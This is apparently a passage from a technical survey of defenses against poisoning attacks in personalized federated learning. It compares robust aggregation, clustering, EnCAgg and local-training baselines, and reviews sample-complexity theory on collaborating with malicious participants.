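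The algorithm somewhat resembles a personalized scheme in that it gives each data point its own parameters, but it keeps them all inside a small ellipse. Fake points can affect the parameters of real ones only by changing the ellipse's shape. Those that change it a lot stand out, and the algorithm removes them.

Semi-verified learning adds a few points known to be real and uses them to choose from the list. Choosing among m candidates takes on the order of log m verified points, for the same reason that testing ten peers instead of one in the calculation above raised the requirement only from 300 examples to 530.

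A server that trains several models can use the same idea, with each client's own data serving as its verified points. Clients in IFCA already choose a model this way, but the theory implies that the server should train a model for every group large enough to be an honest cluster, including groups formed by attackers. If three honest clusters each contain 20 percent of the clients and attackers make up the other 40 percent, the attackers can form two more clusters of the same size. The server then needs five models. If it trains only three, it might merge honest clusters that need different models.

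Attackers can still do harm by staying close to honest clients. Charikar and colleagues point out that when a fake cluster is right beside a real one, the algorithm must either merge the two or risk splitting the real one. Attackers can also gather inside the smallest real cluster.

The chosen candidate may be less accurate than the client's own estimate. Suppose each data point is one client's local estimate of d parameters, with variance σ² in each direction. The client's own squared error is then dσ². With q = 0.2, the best candidate's squared error is on the order of 11.5σ², ignoring constants. Choosing from the list could therefore help when the model has many more than a dozen parameters, but not when it has only one.

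*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies the same weakness. Earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answer chosen from them using trusted data was inaccurate too. For linear classification, Charikar and colleagues call their own general bound essentially vacuous, because a model that gives both classes equal probability already satisfies it. Their theory also assumes a fixed dataset, not messages that change between rounds.

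### Fake clients that cost little

The length of the list depends on the honest share of clients, and attackers can lower that share by adding clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) estimates the cost. It assumes that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1, but that only one device in 100 runs the target application and holds real data. In a federation of 1,000 clients, the attacker could then control about 10 percent of all clients by taking over 100 real ones for $10,000 or by adding 112 fake ones for $112.

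Fake clients do less damage because they have no real data to imitate. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore also tested a hybrid attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to design harmful updates for many fake clients. The table gives the accuracy of a global model on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation when 20 percent of clients were malicious.

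| Attack | Estimated cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | $251 | 32.8% |
| One real client and 249 fake ones | $250 | 13.3% |
| Five real clients and 244 fake ones | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real clients | $20,000 | 10.6% |

The hybrid attack did almost as much damage as the most expensive attack and cost about a fortieth as much or less. The tests did not include personal models, where the effect of these attacks would depend on the method. A client that tests each model on its own data can cope with more fakes by using a somewhat larger validation set. If the server keeps a list, an attacker could spend about $1,000 to add 1,000 fake clients to a federation of 1,000, which would halve every honest group's share and double the number of models the server has to train.

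Verifying devices or accounts makes such attacks harder. Mozaffari and colleagues note that attackers cannot inject large numbers of fake clients into well-protected applications such as Google's phone keyboard. But a client verified as a real device or person can still be dishonest.

### The conflict with secure aggregation

Many defenses require the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each message then looks random by itself, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, which is all the server learns. In the seven-client example, the server would learn only that the updates add up to 20. It could compute the mean, but not the median, Krum or the distances that clustering requires.

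*BoBa* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), a backdoor defense, shows how much a server can learn from one client's update. The network's last layer has one row of weights for each class. In the usual classification setup, a training example pushes the weights in its own class's row up and those in the other rows down. The server can therefore roughly estimate how many examples of each class a client holds by adding up the changes in each row. BoBa uses these estimates to group clients with similar mixtures of classes, then looks for suspicious updates within each group. In a federation of hospitals, the same calculation could reveal which diagnoses each hospital handles.

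BoBa avoids the two-worlds argument by assuming that honest clients differ mainly in how common each class is in their data. Jiang and colleagues report attack success rates below 0.1 percent. But the assumption does not cover honest clients that label the same input differently from one another. Attackers could also falsify the updates that the server uses to infer their data. To prevent attackers from dominating a group, BoBa limits the size of each group and how many groups a client can join.

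Some client-side defenses remain possible under secure aggregation. A client can test the combined model on its own data, lower Ditto's λ or train alone. IFCA with plain averaging could also work, since the server needs only one sum per group. But the client can no longer accept one peer and reject another. Protocols such as EBS-CFL's can restore some of this ability, but each new test needs a protocol that supports it.

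### A filter that starts from known honest clients

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, give the server some trusted information of its own. It knows at least two clients that are certainly honest, and it sees every gradient. In each round:

1. The server reduces each gradient to two numbers, its position along the two directions in which the gradients vary most.
2. It sets a clustering radius equal to one of the shorter distances between known honest clients.
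3. It groups gradients that lie close together, keeps the group that best matches the known honest clients, and sets isolated gradients aside.
4. A small network generates artificial points around the edge of this group, which can link isolated honest gradients to it. The server then clusters again and drops whatever is still outside.
5. It averages the original gradients of the clients that remain.

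With 60 percent of clients malicious, EnCAgg kept about 80 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the LIE and Min-Max attacks, while plain averaging fell below 17 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker that knew the filter and the honest gradients. It kept its updates close to honest ones in the two directions that the server examines and put the harmful changes in other directions. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5 percent with 10 percent of clients malicious and 94.7 percent with 60 percent malicious, while the other methods fell to between 70 and 76 percent at the higher level. The dataset was presumably MNIST, since EnCAgg reached only about 82 percent on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

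This test is more demanding than those most defenses in this field have faced. EnCAgg may have done well because when many attackers make large changes in a hidden direction, the gradients vary more in that direction, which may then become one of the two that the server examines. Attackers could avoid this by spreading small changes over many directions. The proved limit on how far such updates can deviate grows with the number of parameters, so it offers little assurance for large networks.

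The result is weaker evidence about honest clients that differ from the rest. EnCAgg assumes that malicious gradients are farther from honest ones than honest gradients are from one another, which contradicts the two-worlds argument. Zhang and colleagues do not report how they divided the data among clients, so it is unclear how different the honest ones were. Knowing that two general hospitals are honest would not help the server recognize an honest children's hospital. The server would need trusted clients from every group, whereas each client already has trusted data from its own group.

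### An experiment that would settle the disagreement

The tests so far have not included attackers that train to pass the client's own checks. For example, the label-flipping attackers in García Trillos and colleagues' experiment did not adapt to the class-by-class check.

A better test would include several groups of honest clients whose labels partly conflict, plus a few honest clients unlike any group. Each attacker would know its victim's data distribution and selection method, but not its validation examples. It would train a model to match an honest peer on most inputs and do as much harm as possible on a chosen share ρ of them. The researchers would vary ρ from 10 percent down to zero and the number of validation examples from 10 to 3,000.

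They would compare clients that chose peers using their own data with clients that were told which peers were honest. For each, they would measure accuracy on all inputs and on the attacked ones, and count how many useful but unusual honest peers the client rejected. Both sides expect failure when ρ is zero, so the informative cases are those where the client has many more than 3/ρ examples. If the clients that chose for themselves did nearly as well in those cases as those that were told, the defenders would be right that identifying attackers is unnecessary. If they did much worse, the skeptics would be right, because the clients would have chosen badly despite having enough evidence.

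## Whether collaboration under attack beats training alone

A client that collaborates accepts a risk of poisoning that local training avoids, so the benefit of other clients' data has to outweigh that risk. If a defense protects a client but leaves it with a model no better than one it could train alone, the client has gained little from collaborating.

Many papers compare a defense only with an unprotected global model, which is too easy a test. In Li and colleagues' experiments on FEMNIST and Fashion MNIST, local training without any defense beat that model in 10 of 18 attack settings.

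### Tests that include local training

The table gives accuracy in percent. Werner and colleagues tested only honest clients, in groups whose images were rotated or whose labels were changed in different ways.

| Source | Task and method | Malicious clients | Local training | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | FEMNIST, Ditto | none | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| Li and colleagues | FEMNIST, Ditto | 80%, label poisoning | 60.7 | 67.2 |
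| Li and colleagues | FEMNIST, Ditto | 20%, model replacement | 62.0 | 61.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Fashion MNIST, Ditto | none | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Fashion MNIST, Ditto | 50%, model replacement | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| Li and colleagues | CelebA, Ditto | none | 69.2 | 91.4 |
| Li and colleagues | CelebA, Ditto | 50%, label poisoning | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| Werner and colleagues | Rotated MNIST, Ditto | none | 71.3 | 62.0 |
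| Werner and colleagues | Rotated MNIST, IFCA | none | 71.3 | 54.6 |
| Werner and colleagues | Rotated MNIST, Federated-Clustering | none | 71.3 | 75.4 |
| Werner and colleagues | Relabeled MNIST, Federated-Clustering | none | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Allouah and colleagues | Phishing, full robust collaboration | 9 of 20, sign flipping | higher | below 50 |
| Allouah and colleagues | MNIST with little local data, partial collaboration | 3 or 6 of 20, sign flipping | lower | higher |

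Ditto beat local training in 16 of the 18 attack settings on FEMNIST and Fashion MNIST, and its average lead over all 18 was 6.5 points. But its advantage shrank as the attacks became stronger. On FEMNIST, it led by 21 points with no attackers and by 18 points when a fifth of the clients poisoned their labels, but it fell slightly behind when the same share used model replacement.

That last result was partly due to poorly chosen λ. With the best fixed λ, Ditto reached 65.0 percent in the same setting, three points above local training, and clipping raised this to 67.2 percent. The other clients' data was therefore still useful, but clients that chose λ for themselves did not benefit from it.

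When 20 percent of clients used model replacement on CelebA, the median beat Ditto by 18 points. Ditto's accuracy was about what clients achieved by training alone in the other CelebA tests. It protected its clients but lost nearly all the benefit of collaboration, while the median kept most of it.

The local baseline may also have been weaker than necessary. When Li and colleagues compared personalization methods, they used the same learning rate for all but one of them, apparently including local training. That rate had been tuned for federated averaging on clean data. Tuning local training separately might have narrowed Ditto's lead.

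### When honest clients conflict

In the rotation test, Ditto and IFCA did worse than local training even though nobody attacked. Ditto's 62.0 percent understates what it can do, because Werner and colleagues fixed λ at 1. They did so because tuning drove λ to zero, which turns Ditto into local training. A tuned Ditto would therefore have matched local training's 71.3 percent. The tuning result also shows that clients using Ditto in this test did best when they ignored the global model.

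Federated-Clustering, in which each client averages only the gradients near its own, beat local training. However, clients that were told their true cluster reached 84.7 percent on the rotation task and 85.1 percent on the relabeling task. Federated-Clustering achieved less than a third of their gain over local training on rotation and less than a fifth on relabeling. One likely reason is that random subgroups left each client with only about four true peers at a time.

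Werner and colleagues note that their relabeling task resembles a label-flipping attack, since from the viewpoint of one cluster, three-quarters of all clients have the wrong labels. The result is therefore some evidence that a client can benefit from its peers despite heavy but crude poisoning. But honest clients with other labels are not trying to get past the filter, as real attackers might. Their test with real attackers didn't include local training for comparison, so it doesn't show whether collaboration was still worthwhile.

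Allouah and colleagues did include both attackers and local training in their experiments. Besides the MNIST case in the table, partial collaboration was best on the phishing task with three attackers among 20 clients, and in some tests with 200 clients holding only 32 images each. With nine attackers among 20 clients, lowering the collaboration level c greatly improved on full collaboration, but much of that improvement presumably came from moving back toward local training.

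Some more recent tests have not compared collaboration under attack with local training. In 2026, Toso and colleagues tested shared layers against attackers but did not report results for local training, while *Perplexity Predicts Protection* reported those results but included no attackers. A convincing test would need both attackers and a local training baseline tuned as carefully as the defense.

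### Which peers can help at all

Theory gives an upper limit on what a client can gain even when everyone is honest. Even, Massoulié and Scaman (2022), in *Sample Optimality and All-for-all Strategies in Personalized Federated and Collaborative Learning*, measure the distance from client i to client j by how much worse client j's best model does on client i's data than client i's own best model. Suppose client i wants an expected loss within ε of the best possible. For convex losses, they prove that in the worst case each client must supply at least on the order of

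r²B² / (ε² Nᵢ)

examples. Here r bounds the size of the best parameters, B bounds the size of the gradients, and Nᵢ is the number of clients, including client i itself, whose distance from client i is at most about ε. A client training alone needs the same number with Nᵢ = 1. Collaboration can therefore reduce the data needed by at most a factor proportional to the number of close peers. A simple method achieves this up to constants: the client averages the gradients of its close peers equally and ignores everyone else's.

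Which clients are similar enough to help depends on the client's target error, ε. Suppose that, of 99 other clients, 19 have the same task, 30 have models that would raise the client's loss by 0.03, and 50 have models that would raise it by 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the client can pool data with 49 others, but with ε = 0.005, only the 19 with the same task are useful. Ignoring constants, a client with m examples can reach an error of about 1/√m alone, so the more data it has, the more similar other clients must be to improve its result.

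These results assume that the client knows the distances in advance. Even and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't, using 100 clients that each estimated a number between 0 and 1. Collaboration lost little when random errors of up to 0.18 affected the values used to compute the distances. With errors of up to 0.5, it still did better than either local training or a single model. But attackers would choose the errors, and could make a harmful client look close. The researchers leave open how much data a client needs when it also has to work out which clients to learn from.

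### What malicious participants cost

A separate line of theory concerns how many examples a whole group needs. *Collaborative PAC Learning* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2017) studies k participants with different kinds of input but one correct labeling rule. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct," a standard definition of successful learning.) It defines overhead as the total number of examples the group needs, divided by the number one participant would need alone. Separate training has an overhead of k. If everyone is honest, the paper's algorithms reduce this to the order of ln k when each participant may have a different classifier, and (ln k)² when all must share one. *Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) lowers the overhead for a shared classifier to the order of ln k.

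When everyone is honest and agrees on the labels, personal classifiers save little or nothing compared with a shared one. But in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, Mingda Qiao proves that no algorithm can guarantee a shared classifier that suits every honest participant if even one participant may be malicious. The algorithm cannot tell which of two conflicting participants is lying, but it can still give each of them a classifier that fits their own labels.

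With n participants, a share η of them malicious, the overhead for personal classifiers is on the order of

ηn + ln n,

provided that n is at most proportional to the complexity of the classifiers. With 100 participants, five of them malicious, this is about 10 if the constants are ignored, compared with 100 for separate training. As n grows, the saving approaches a factor of 1/η, so adding more participants stops helping unless the malicious share falls.

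No algorithm can avoid the ηn term in the worst case. In Qiao's proof, one honest participant has informative data, and the other honest participants have data that is uninformative about the labeling rule. Each attacker imitates the informative participant but labels its data by its own random rule. The algorithm has to learn a separate classifier for the informative participant and each attacker, and the informative participant gets no help from anyone, just like a client with unusual data and no true peers.

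In the algorithm that achieves the bound, collaboration saves data because testing a classifier takes far fewer examples than learning one. In each round, the algorithm looks for a classifier that fits all the data from at least nine-tenths of the remaining participants and tests it on fresh examples from each of them. Participants for whom it works keep it and leave. If the classifiers have complexity 1,000 and the target error is 10 percent, the formulas give about 70 examples for testing and 23,000 for learning, again without their constants.

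However, the guaranteed benefit covers only federations with few attackers, because the algorithm has all remaining participants train alone once attackers could make up more than a tenth of them. With five attackers among 100 participants, up to 49 could be left to train alone. With 11 attackers, everyone trains alone from the start. A finer analysis could probably raise the one-tenth threshold.

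The algorithm can also require too much computation, because it may have to examine every group that contains at least nine-tenths of the participants. There are 211 such groups among 20 participants and about 19 trillion among 100. Qiao conjectured that no efficient algorithm could do much better than separate training when the number of attackers grows with the size of the federation, and supported this by relating the problem to finding large cliques in graphs, which is known to be hard.

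### When honest clients share one distribution

Collaboration looks more promising if all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) studies N data sources with m examples each. Attackers control a share α < 1/2 of the sources and may replace the data in those sources with anything.

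The learner compares every pair of datasets by finding the model whose average loss differs most between the two. It trusts a source if this difference is small for at least half of the other sources, and then trains on all the trusted data. With k honest sources, its error above the best possible is typically at most on the order of

1/√(km) + α/√m,

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the error from pooling all the honest data. The second arises because honest datasets differ from one another by chance, by about 1/√m, so attackers can shift their data by a similar amount without standing out.

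An honest client training alone would have an error of about 1/√m. With 20 sources, four of them malicious, the formula gives an error 45 percent as large. Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that every honest party can benefit from sharing when the malicious share is reasonably small. Including the constants in their theorem raises that figure to about 85 percent, and with five malicious sources the guaranteed gain disappears. Both figures compare upper bounds, so the actual benefit could be larger.

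They also prove that the error can't always fall below the order of α/m, however many sources join, so extra sources can't fully replace extra examples from each source. A learner that merges all the data without tracking which source each example came from does even worse, because attackers can keep its error above a fixed level no matter how much data there is.

The result assumes that honest clients share a single distribution, which seriously limits its use in personalized learning. If honest clients fall into four equal groups, each resembles fewer than half of the others, so no client qualifies as trusted under the rule. The result can apply within a correctly formed group, but α is then the attackers' share of that group, which they can raise by concentrating their clients there.

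### Who gains

Clients with little data and many true peers gain the most. The table below applies the formula from Konstantinov and colleagues, omitting constants, to one correctly formed group. The last column gives the error as a percentage of the error a client would have if it trained alone.

| Honest clients in the group | Attackers in the group | Error relative to local training |
|---|---|---|
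| 50 | 5 | 23% |
| 50 | 20 | 43% |
| 5 | 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 5 | no guarantee |

Clients with little data tend to gain more from collaboration because they have more room to improve. Without an attack, Ditto raised accuracy by 21 points for writers in FEMNIST, but by fewer than seven for clients on Fashion MNIST, who already reached 87.6 percent alone. A client has little reason to collaborate if it has plenty of data, has no similar peers, or has as many attackers as peers in its group. The same applies if a backdoor would be worse for it than losing a few points of accuracy, because none of these comparisons accounts for backdoors, and a client that trains alone can't pick one up from another client.

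A client unsure whether to collaborate can also train a local model and keep whichever model does better on its validation data. This protects it well only when the difference in accuracy is large. By the earlier calculation for comparing error rates, a client would need about 50 validation examples to recognize Ditto's gain on FEMNIST without attackers. It would need about 580 to recognize an improvement from 62 to 68.5 percent, which is closer to Ditto's average gain under attack. Many of the clients that most need help have fewer than 580 examples in total.
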